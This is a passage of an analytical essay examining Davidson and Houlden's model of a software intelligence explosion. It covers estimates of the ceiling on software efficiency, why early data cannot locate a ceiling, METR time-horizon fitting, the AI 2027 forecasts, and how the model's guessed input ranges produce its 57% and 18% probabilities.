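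The contrast with hardware supports his view. Davidson and colleagues could base their ceiling for chips on Landauer's principle, but nobody has derived a comparable limit on the ability a system could acquire from a given amount of computation.

Davidson conceded much of this. He called the figure for learning algorithms "especially ungrounded" and said it stood for all other possible improvements. He had included it because a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements might exist, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. He also accepted that the real uncertainty about the limit is much greater than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The paper now says that the gains from escaping biological constraints and from better learning algorithms could plausibly exceed its upper figures.

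He did not accept that the paper has no evidence about the size of an explosion, and he listed five kinds:

- Returns to research may already be too low for progress to accelerate.
- Ten OOMs would be a very large gain by historical standards, more than many technologies have achieved in total, and returns could fall below the threshold along the way.
- The estimated gap between ASARA and human learning could have come out much larger or smaller than it did.
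- Readers can see roughly where the figures for more data, relevant data and human variation come from.
- People with relevant expertise could have failed to think of any large improvements over the brain, but they thought of several.

The first two are reasons to think that progress might stop well before any ceiling, which matters for the forecast but doesn't help locate the ceiling. The third concerns the distance up to the brain. Only the last two concern the distance beyond it, and they mostly show that some improvement is possible. If an interviewee can name a way to beat the brain, that is a reason to raise the bottom of the range, but it doesn't help much in estimating the top. Davidson acknowledged that the paper has no explicit argument against some of the gains being enormous, so a reader who already believed that one of them was enormous would have little reason to change their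 mind.

Scholl's objection therefore holds for the upper ends of the ranges but is weaker for the lower ends. A total gain of 4 OOMs needs only a factor of 10 from more data and a factor of 3 from each of the other six gains, and several of those are easy to believe. Davidson thought a week of research and interviews with experts could substantially improve the estimate. It might well improve the lower figures, but more interviews about gains nobody has seen would produce more guesses about how large they could be.

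### Reasons to expect a lower ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's range starts at 6 OOMs above ASARA, yet they cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) as doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. These views are closer than they look, because an explosion can end long before software reaches its limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with r starting at 1.2, progress stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance to the limit, which is exactly one OOM if the limit is 6 OOMs away. The remaining difference is that the model then allows several more OOMs of progress at a declining pace.

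The gain recorded for GPT-2, a little under 3 OOMs, offers little precedent for a range that starts at 6. Annual rates sound more impressive, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence indicates that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost an OOM.

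Researchers usually measure each year's efficiency gain at the abilities of that period. Multiplying the yearly gains links one level of ability to the next, much as a price index links one year's shopping basket to another's, so a high annual rate doesn't mean that the computing power needed for any one ability has fallen by a huge factor. By the older estimate of a doubling every eight months, training efficiency for language models rose by about 5 OOMs between 2012 and 2023, or 3 to 8 OOMs given the uncertainty in the doubling time. On this measure, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range is only a little beyond past gains. But computing power grew rapidly throughout those years, and their ceiling has to be reachable without any further increase in it.

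That condition may matter a great deal. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature and ran some small tests to find out whether the best algorithmic improvements depend on large amounts of computation, as one of its members describes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The team found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate, so researchers couldn't simply have discovered them at small scale and then scaled them up. If future advances are similar, software could in principle have room for 16 OOMs of improvement, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could find only a few of them.

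Epoch AI also argues that the number of OOMs an explosion lasts depends on how strongly labour and computation complement each other, an argument that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes and disputes. Davidson and Houlden's seven gains describe the best learner that could exist. Their simulation needs an estimate of the best learner that AI researchers could find with the computers they have, and that learner could be much worse.

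### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Finnveden didn't find the uncapped total of 14 OOMs so extreme, given that it describes what arbitrarily powerful technology could achieve. He pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted picking a favourable example. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the seven gains all start from the level of the brain. He suggested that a fairer comparison is how far chips could exceed the brain's energy efficiency, which he estimated at about 6 OOMs. Nothing links that number to the limits of learning, but if learning happened to have the same room for improvement beyond the brain, the total above ASARA would be about 10 OOMs, near the middle of the published range.

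Finnveden made a stronger point about the historical record, which measures savings in computation at a fixed ability. Davidson and Houlden's range describes gains in ability at fixed computation, where they expect much more room for improvement. Savings of sixteen OOMs would reduce ASARA's assumed 1e28 FLOP to 1e12 FLOP, which is too little to train a researcher. A brain performs that much computation in about a millisecond by Carlsmith's central estimate. Gains in ability at fixed computation face no such obvious barrier, so small savings at a fixed ability are poor evidence that the ceiling on those gains is low. Davidson agreed that this weakened his case against a higher ceiling.

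He knew of no data on gains in ability at fixed computation, but he described how to collect some. Researchers could use today's methods to train the best model they can with as much computation as GPT-2 or GPT-3 used. They could then extend the scaling curves from that period to estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to match it. The results would be more relevant than the existing record, at least for gains of a few OOMs. This comparison becomes impossible at the top of the range. With a gain of 16 OOMs, 1e28 FLOP would accomplish what 1e44 FLOP would with ASARA's software. A training run of 1e44 FLOP on 2025 chips would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about seven hours.

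It is also unclear whether a single number can describe the ceiling. Another reader of the earlier estimate noted that the best algorithmic improvements often change how the compute needed for a task grows with its size. If a method's compute rises with the square of a text's length, switching to one whose compute rises in direct proportion cuts the total by a factor of roughly 1,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens and a million for a text of a million tokens. The number of OOMs gained therefore depends on which tasks one averages over. If more capable AI takes on larger tasks, the distance to the limit could grow as software improves.

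### The total

Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain to the 2 to 6 between ASARA and the brain gives the published range of 6 to 16, with a midpoint of 11. Even the bottom of this range would be a large change. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess that 6 OOMs of effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. By that guess, 30,000 expert-level AIs working at 30 times human speed would become 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed.

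Six months earlier, Davidson and colleagues had put the total higher, at 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 13. They assumed a gap of 5 OOMs between AI training and human learning, then added 4 to 12 for gains beyond the brain. Finnveden's later correction would have widened their range to 9 to 19 OOMs and raised its midpoint to 14. The later midpoint is 2 OOMs lower because Davidson and Houlden, without any new measurement of learning efficiency, assumed that ASARA would need less training computation and capped the gains beyond the brain at 10 OOMs.

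## Why early data cannot locate a ceiling or choose a curve

The record of AI progress can't show whether the ceiling on software is 6 or 16 OOMs away, because growth far below a ceiling looks almost the same wherever the ceiling is. The logistic curve, which biologists use for a population filling a habitat, shows how small the difference is:

growth rate of y = k · (1 − y/L)

Here y is the size of the population, k is its growth rate when food and space are plentiful, and L is the ceiling. The population grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off as it approaches L. When y is a millionth of L, the bracket equals 0.999999, so the ceiling slows growth by one part in a million. Moving the ceiling from 6 OOMs above y to 16 would speed growth up by the same amount.

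The population is also only about one part in a million smaller than it would be with no ceiling. If each measurement had a typical error of 5%, a researcher would need about 2.5 billion independent measurements to reduce the error in their average to the size of this difference. Even that assumes the researcher already knows k exactly, but in practice they have to estimate it from the same data.

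The signs of a ceiling appear late. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only 1% when the population reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, and by 10% when it reaches a tenth. If software followed such a curve and initially improved tenfold a year, its growth rate would be down 10% only about a year before growth that never slowed would have reached the ceiling.

### Fitting S-curves to the early part of the data

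A sigmoid, or S-curve, accelerates and then levels off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why forecasts based on these curves so often fail. Any such curve combines a growth term with a damping term, which is the bracket in the logistic equation. Early data contain much information about the growth term but almost none about the damping term.

In one of their examples, the damping term is 1 until the population reaches half its ceiling, and then starts to fall. Two populations with different ceilings therefore grow identically until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it. Before that point, no one could tell them apart, even with infinitely many perfect measurements.

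Three perfectly accurate measurements are enough to determine all the parameters of a logistic curve, but early data don't show that the damping is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues call the confidence gained by assuming a logistic curve "spurious certainty". They give the example of a new technology, whose first users may behave quite differently from the majority, so their behaviour may not help predict how many people will eventually use it.

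Early data can leave the ceiling uncertain even when we know the right type of curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits logistic curves to artificial data generated from a logistic curve. When the data cover only the early and middle parts of the curve, they are compatible with an extremely wide range of ceilings.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low and too early. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that programs that fit S-curves make them level off as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It therefore advises forecasters to prefer the answer with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found a related problem when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic. Until the epidemic began to slow, each forecast put the turning point close to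 the date it was made.

Real forecasts have failed in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 cases would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote a little over a year later, the actual number was already more than ten times that.

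Davidson and Houlden avoid this mistake because they estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with the brain, not by fitting a curve to past progress. But they still have to assume how progress slows as it approaches the ceiling, and the same lack of data makes that assumption uncertain.

### The assumed decline of r

In their model, r falls steadily towards zero, which slows progress much earlier than logistic damping would. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, r has lost half its value after 5.5 OOMs, while logistic damping would have slowed progress by only about three parts in a million.

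Because r falls in a straight line, it is easy to calculate when progress stops accelerating:

OOMs gained before r falls to 1 = D · (1 − 1/r₀)

D is the distance to the ceiling in OOMs, and r₀ is the value of r when ASARA arrives. The table gives the result for several starting values.

| r when ASARA arrives | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | Ceiling 11 OOMs away | Ceiling 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
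| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

The starting value of r affects how long the acceleration lasts more than the ceiling does. Raising r from 1.2 to 3.6 makes the acceleration last more than four times as long, while raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude makes it last less than three times as long.

Davidson and Houlden make r fall to zero at the ceiling because no amount of research can double software efficiency again once it gets there. They also point out that most fields have worse returns than software, so software's returns may fall toward theirs as it matures. These are good reasons to expect r to fall, but they don't show whether it falls steadily, early or late.

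Suppose instead that r stays at 1.2 until software reaches the ceiling. Eleven OOMs correspond to 11 years of overall progress, or 88 doublings of software in the model's labour units. With p at 0.3, each doubling raises the pace of progress by about 3.5%, so progress at the ceiling is 21 times as fast as when ASARA arrived. If r falls linearly from 1.2, the pace peaks at about 1.3 times its initial level and then slows. Holding r constant until the ceiling also raises the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one from 18% to about a third.

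Davidson and Houlden write that their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far from its limits, perhaps because further gains require enormous experiments that a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run. Or returns might stay near their present level until software is within one OOM of the ceiling. In a later discussion, Davidson gave an example that suggests the model may be too aggressive. If r were 4 today and the ceiling 15 OOMs away, r would stay above 1 for more than 11 OOMs in the model, but he thought there was a good chance it would drop below 1 after a few.

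If r did fall in a straight line, measuring the decline would reveal the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r would fall by 0.2 with each OOM if the ceiling were 6 OOMs away and by 0.075 if it were 16 away. After 3 OOMs of progress, r would differ by less than 0.4 between the two cases, but Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition has a 90% range 1.6 wide. Researchers would need much more precise estimates to detect the difference, and the result would be useful only if the decline was a straight line.

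Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to a ceiling on software. Ord points to the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce its successor. Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if this time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. He expects faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. Training runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this delay developers could avoid, for example by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. Past progress doesn't show how short the generation time could become, because people have taken part in every generation so far.

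### From human researchers to superhuman ones

Every measurement of r comes from cases where more human researchers worked on a problem. In the simulation, the researchers are AI systems that soon become more capable than any person, and the model counts their gains in capability as extra copies. Ten years of progress is 80 doublings in these units, so the model treats the resulting AI as about 1e24 times as many researchers as it started with.

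One reader of the paper objected that a much more intelligent researcher might do in a month what no number of people could. The reader imagined a clever person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would approach research differently from everyone before them, and might easily make many discoveries that nobody else could. The rate at which human researchers have run out of easy discoveries would then be a poor guide to how fast this person would run out of them. Each new AI system that was more intelligent than all its predecessors might have the same advantage.

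Davidson agreed that most of the progress in an explosion would probably come from greater intelligence rather than greater numbers. In his example, making researchers one standard deviation more productive, within the human range, helps as much as tripling their number, and either change speeds up progress 1.5-fold. The model then assumes that each further standard deviation also speeds up progress 1.5-fold, even beyond the human range.

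He acknowledged that this makes two unrealistic assumptions, that capability can be exchanged for copies and that extra copies keep helping however many there are. Literal copies would help less and less as their number grew. But most of the model's "copies" stand for greater intelligence, which might go on helping, so he hoped the two errors would roughly cancel.

They cancel only if intelligence keeps helping at the rate observed among people. The model underestimates the explosion if each further step above the human range helps more than the last, as the reader's argument implies, and overestimates it if each step helps less. Davidson agreed that the argument was a reason to expect larger returns above the human range. He suggested looking for a trend within the human range by checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best matters more than similar gaps lower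 down. That comparison would be worth making, but it would include no data from above the best human researcher.

How much research speeds up as effective training compute grows is uncertain even within the human range. After the reader's question, Davidson calculated that his median inputs imply a fourfold speed-up for every tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training. A separate estimate, based on a survey of AI researchers and a guess about how much effective compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones, gave a 2.2-fold speed-up, which he had first put at 1.5 before another commenter corrected an error. Davidson thought he might have given capability too much weight, although the lower figure implausibly implied that running twice as many copies would be better than doubling the effective compute used to train them. Over six tenfold increases, a fourfold speed-up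 each time compounds to about 4,000-fold, and a 2.2-fold speed-up to about 110-fold.

The source of training data would change as well. Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from training on text that people had already written, and that automated researchers couldn't find another supply as large as the internet. Davidson replied that a lack of careful thinking about data was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most work on the subject. AI systems would have to create their own training material, for example by practising tasks in virtual environments they build. He thought this might work better than internet text in some ways, because the systems could aim the material at the skills they most needed. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. They note that systems can learn from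 their own attempts at mathematics and coding, where results are easy to check, but it isn't clear how widely this method will work. The historical estimates of r come from years when data was easier to get, so they can't show how returns would change when it is harder to get.

### How curves change the measurements

The best-known data on the growth of AI abilities come from METR, a research non-profit. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Many forecasts extrapolate the growth of these horizons, but each horizon is itself an estimate that depends on a choice of curve.

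METR's standard formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a note of March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much this choice matters. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

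The formula's effect is clearest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the system's results. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve extends further at the long end, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it there.

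METR then tried about ten other reasonable ways of fitting the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. For the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, the ratio was about 2. Estimates for other systems varied less because their horizons were further from the edge of the data.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks rely mostly on estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Correcting for this noise lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, depending on the curve. But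 the correction is itself an extrapolation, in which the analyst adds increasing noise to the data, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend backwards to guess what noiseless data would give. METR considers the correction very uncertain. It thinks the largest source of error is which tasks happen to be in the suite, and that this often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

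Lowering a horizon from 12 hours to 7 changes it by less than one doubling. If horizons double every four to seven months, this delays a forecast by roughly three to five months. The choice of curve for future growth affects the forecast much more.

How to interpret METR's trend also depends on the scale used to measure ability. METR assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A tenfold gain in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours would be. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks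 better than METR's formula did.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But their result means that ability isn't necessarily improving steadily, even if horizons measured in human working time grow at a steady exponential rate. Someone who extrapolates horizons to tasks lasting months also has to assume that difficulty keeps rising with length as it does for tasks of a few hours, and METR has no tasks long enough to test that assumption.

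### How curves change the forecasts

METR's original 2025 report found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data, using 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025. The mean squared error is about 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

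This comparison favours the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, so the longest and most recent ones count most. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, so the same percentage error counts equally for every system. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. Sandberg and colleagues would also expect an S-curve fitted too early to have an inflection point like this one, less than six months before the last data point.

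Later results count against this curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, so horizons could at most double after that. A 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit the curve only if the leading systems had already reached 6 hours by June 2025, and none was close. This doesn't rule out a plateau at a higher level. Ge and colleagues never claimed to have a rigorous forecast. They regard continued exponential growth as plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either possibility.

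As an alternative, they suggest that several S-curves together can look like one exponential. They model a system's ability as the product of its basic language skills and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. In this model, basic skills began to level off in November 2024, but reasoning would not level off until June 2026, a year after the single curve's inflection point. Growth can continue if another breakthrough comes before then, but the earlier data can't show whether one will arrive.

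Other forecasters have chosen curves that bend upwards. *AI 2027* relied partly on a model that extrapolated METR's horizons to predict when AI would match the best human programmers. One version of the model assumed faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. A physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2025 that this curve had little support in theory or data and largely determined the results.

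If the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting value. A system that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours after about 31 months. A system with a starting horizon a thousand times shorter, just under a second, gets there only about a year later. Under ordinary exponential growth with the same first doubling, the second system would be more than four years behind. The assumed curve therefore makes the forecast depend surprisingly little on how capable AI is today, which is the one quantity that METR measures.

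The forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but still defended faster-than-exponential growth. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. If such AI is possible, this is a reasonable argument about the distant part of the curve. But it doesn't show that the change has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% or 30% less.

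In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model. It still starts from METR's trend, but it also simulates how growth in computation and research labour might slow, and how AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Users can choose an exponential curve, or one that bends upwards or downwards. The new model's median date for full automation of coding is between late 2030 and 2032, depending on the inputs, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier model. The group attributes most of this delay of three to five years to better modelling, especially of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, and less to new evidence.

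The revision could be a real improvement, and the forecasters had partly anticipated it. Eli Lifland, one of them, distrusted the earlier model enough to put his own median at 2030 when the model's was December 2028. With his inputs, the new model's median is late 2030, and he again adds about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes he hasn't found and possible data shortages.

In the AI Futures model, the main driver of the explosion after coding is automated is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Davidson and Houlden instead extrapolate gains in efficiency. The explosion can sustain itself if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, so the model can produce anything from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more computing power becomes available. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, considers it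 the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusts its estimates of takeoff speed less than its estimates of when coding will be automated. METR's horizons at least provide a trend to extrapolate for coding, but nobody has a comparable series for the research taste of AI systems that work without human researchers.

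## How guessed ranges become probabilities

Each run of Davidson and Houlden's Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each of the four inputs and records how much progress occurs in the model's fastest year. The probability of at least three years of progress in one year is the share of runs in which that happens.

Suppose all four draws land on their medians. The first doubling takes about 11 days. Three years of overall progress require 24 doublings in the model's labour units, and ten years require 80. Because r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 OOMs away, the doubling time falls slightly and then rises, and the 24th doubling comes after about seven and a half months. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 35 times, which equals a little over four years of progress. This run therefore counts towards the three-year outcome but not the ten-year one.

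Random sampling adds a small error. For a probability near 50%, the typical error is half a percentage point with 10,000 runs and a tenth of a point with 200,000. The published three-year figure is 57% in one table and 56% in another, probably because of sampling error. Uncertainty about the ranges matters far more, and extra runs don't reduce it.

### The shape and the ends of the ranges

Davidson and Houlden draw the speed-up, r and p from log-uniform distributions, which treat equal ratios as equally likely. A value of r between 0.4 and 1.2 is as likely as one between 1.2 and 3.6, because each interval spans a factor of three. For any x inside the range,

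chance that r exceeds x = ln(3.6/x) ÷ ln(3.6/0.4)

When x is 1, this gives 58%, which is the published "about 60%" chance that progress accelerates after ASARA arrives. It depends only on the two ends of the range for r.

The distance to the limit is assumed to be uniformly distributed between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, so the chance that it exceeds 10 is 60%. Because each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, the factor by which software could improve has a log-uniform distribution.

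These distributions are reasonable for someone who knows a number only roughly and has no reason to favour one part of the range. But they cut off abruptly at the ends, so r can be 3.5 but never 3.7. A bell-shaped distribution on the same logarithmic scale, with 5% of its draws beyond each end of the range, would give r a 61% chance of exceeding 1, so the choice of shape makes little difference near the middle.

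The edges of a guessed range matter more for extreme outcomes. Because the limit is never more than 16 OOMs away, no run can contain more than 16 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster than today without a major paradigm shift. Their stated reason is that 30 years of progress would need 30 OOMs of efficiency gains. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on their argument about the limit. The simulation adds no support for it, since no draw could have contradicted it.

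Widening a range to admit ignorance also makes extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose the range for r extended a factor of ten on each side of 1.2 instead of a factor of three. The chance that r exceeds 1 would hardly change, falling from 58% to 54%. But the chance that it exceeds 2.2, which would mean a violent explosion, would rise from 22% to 37%, and the chance that it is below 0.6, which would mean an early stall, would rise from 18% to 35%.

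### Where the 57% and the 18% come from

Lukas Finnveden, who found the error in the sum of gains over the brain, also worked out why the model gives the probabilities it does. He changed one input at a time in the online version and looked for a simple explanation of each result.

To estimate the chance of three years of progress in one, he started from the case where r stays at 1. Software then has to improve six times as fast as before, and the speed-up exceeds 6 in 60% of draws. Success is very likely if r is well above 1 and very unlikely if it is well below, but near 1 the result depends on the speed-up. With the limit at 11 OOMs and p at 0.3, the speed-up has to be about 18 if r starts at 0.8, about 8 if it starts at 1, and about 5 if it starts at 1.2. The medians of r and the speed-up are both slightly better than they need to be, so success is slightly more likely than not. Finnveden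 found that the decline of r as software approaches the limit lowers the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

Ten years of progress gives small changes in speed much longer to compound, so r becomes more important and the initial speed-up less so. When Finnveden removed the limit, the chance of ten years in one rose to about 60%, roughly the chance that r exceeds 1. When he instead fixed r at its highest value, 3.6, the chance was again about 60%, which is the chance that the limit is more than 10 OOMs away. If both conditions have to hold and the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

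0.58 × 0.60 = 0.35

He then removed the gradual decline by holding r constant until software reached the limit, and the simulation gave 33%. A simple product calculated from the ends of two ranges is therefore within two percentage points of the simulated result.

The published figure is 18% because r starts to fall with the first doubling, so a draw that barely meets both conditions fails. As a rough guess at the margin needed, Finnveden suggested requiring a limit of at least 11 OOMs and an r of at least 1.5. Half of the draws meet the first requirement and 40% meet the second, which gives 20%. In runs of the recursion with the speed-up and p at their medians, the margin needed for r depends strongly on the limit.

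| Distance to the limit, in OOMs | Smallest starting r that gives ten years in one | Chance of drawing an r that high |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | None | 0% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 11 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 12 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 14 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 40% |

Averaging the last column over all limits from 6 to 16 OOMs gives about 18%, the same as the published figure. At the median limit of 11 OOMs, r has to start at almost twice its own median, because it loses ten elevenths of its value before software completes ten years of progress. The difference between 33% and 18% comes entirely from assuming that r declines in a straight line, and no data support that path over any other.

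### Moving the limit

After Finnveden corrected the sum of the gains over the brain from 12 OOMs to 14, Davidson raised the top of the range for those gains from 10 OOMs to 16 and reran the simulation. The new range covered the corrected sum and left 2 OOMs in case some of the individual ranges were too narrow. The total distance from ASARA to the limit could then be as much as 22 OOMs.

The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress, in either a year or four months, rose by about 10 percentage points from around 15%. The chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. Under the original range, the limit is more than 15 OOMs away in only a tenth of draws, and only slightly more than 15 in those. Under the wider range, it is more than 15 OOMs away in 44% of draws. Davidson thought 16 OOMs beyond the brain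 was too high, but accepted that someone could reasonably use that figure and raise the probabilities accordingly.

The calculation behind the previous table also shows what happens if the top of the range moves down.

| Range for the limit, in OOMs | Chance that it exceeds 10 | Chance of ten years in one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 33% | 7% |
| 6 to 16 | 60% | 18% |
| 6 to 22 | 75% | 27% |

Three years of progress require only 3 OOMs of room, and the lowest limit in the simulation leaves 6 OOMs. Someone who rejects every guess about how far AI could surpass the brain can therefore still accept the 57%, if they accept the lowest limit and the ranges for the speed-up and r. The 18%, however, changes almost fourfold across three ranges for the limit with the same lower end, and the evidence on learning efficiency isn't enough to determine which range is best.

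Comparisons with other forecasts also depend on the assumed limit. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, the median timeline in *AI 2027* packs ten years of progress into 13 months, and their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that. This makes *AI 2027* look aggressive but not extreme, whereas it would have looked extreme if they had assumed a limit of at most 12 OOMs.

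### Changing the equations

Davidson and Houlden also test whether their results depend on the equations, using two variants of the model. One accounts for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. As progress speeds up, training has to get faster too, or it would slow progress down. They assume that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, and that developers use one doubling of software to halve it. If software previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, which is their rough median for an explosion, it now has to double six times.

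The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% with retraining and 17% without, even though retraining should slow the explosion. This is probably because the same rule works in reverse. When progress slows, developers can let training run longer and put the savings into better AI, so the slowdown near the limit also becomes gentler. The two effects roughly cancel in this model. But the variant doesn't test the possibility that training has a minimum duration, because it assumes that developers can always shorten training by using more efficient software.

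The other variant simulates the years before ASARA, with r ranging from 0.57 to 5.1 and the limit from 9 to 19 OOMs. These ranges give a 74% chance that r exceeds 1 and a 90% chance that the limit exceeds 10 OOMs, so Finnveden's product rises from 35% to 67%. The simulated chance of ten years of progress in one also nearly doubles, to 32%. Davidson later said that this variant gives a slower takeoff than the main model when the inputs are the same, so the increase comes from the new ranges, and the more realistic treatment of the years before ASARA partly offsets it.

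### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli applies the same method to his model of efficiency and capability. He asks only whether progress would keep accelerating, not how much of it would fit into a year. In his model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do a growing share of them.

If AI becomes more efficient without becoming more capable, it does its own tasks ever faster, but people hold up the rest. If it becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour never grows. Each failure gives rise to its own condition:

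efficiency returns = g_ν ÷ g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R)

An explosion requires both to exceed 1. g_ν is the yearly growth in efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, g_R is the growth of research labour, and g_h is the growth of METR's 50% time horizon. The share of that horizon growth due to better software is s, and k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between the tasks that make up research. The growth rates are in natural-log units, so a growth rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year.

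| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal |
| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

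A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It has no cutoff at either end, so most draws, but not all, fall within the ranges for g_ν and g_h.

The efficiency returns are 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

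The capability estimate depends on a new way of measuring how much research AI can do. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He estimates how much of the work lies in long tasks from the 15 METR tasks with measured human times of more than four hours. This gives a value of 1.31 for k, which determines how quickly the remaining work shrinks as the horizon grows. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If he had started the fit at one hour instead of four, k would have been 0.52 and each doubling would have automated only 30%. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than real research and are scored automatically, so even a well-measured k might not describe the work at an AI company.

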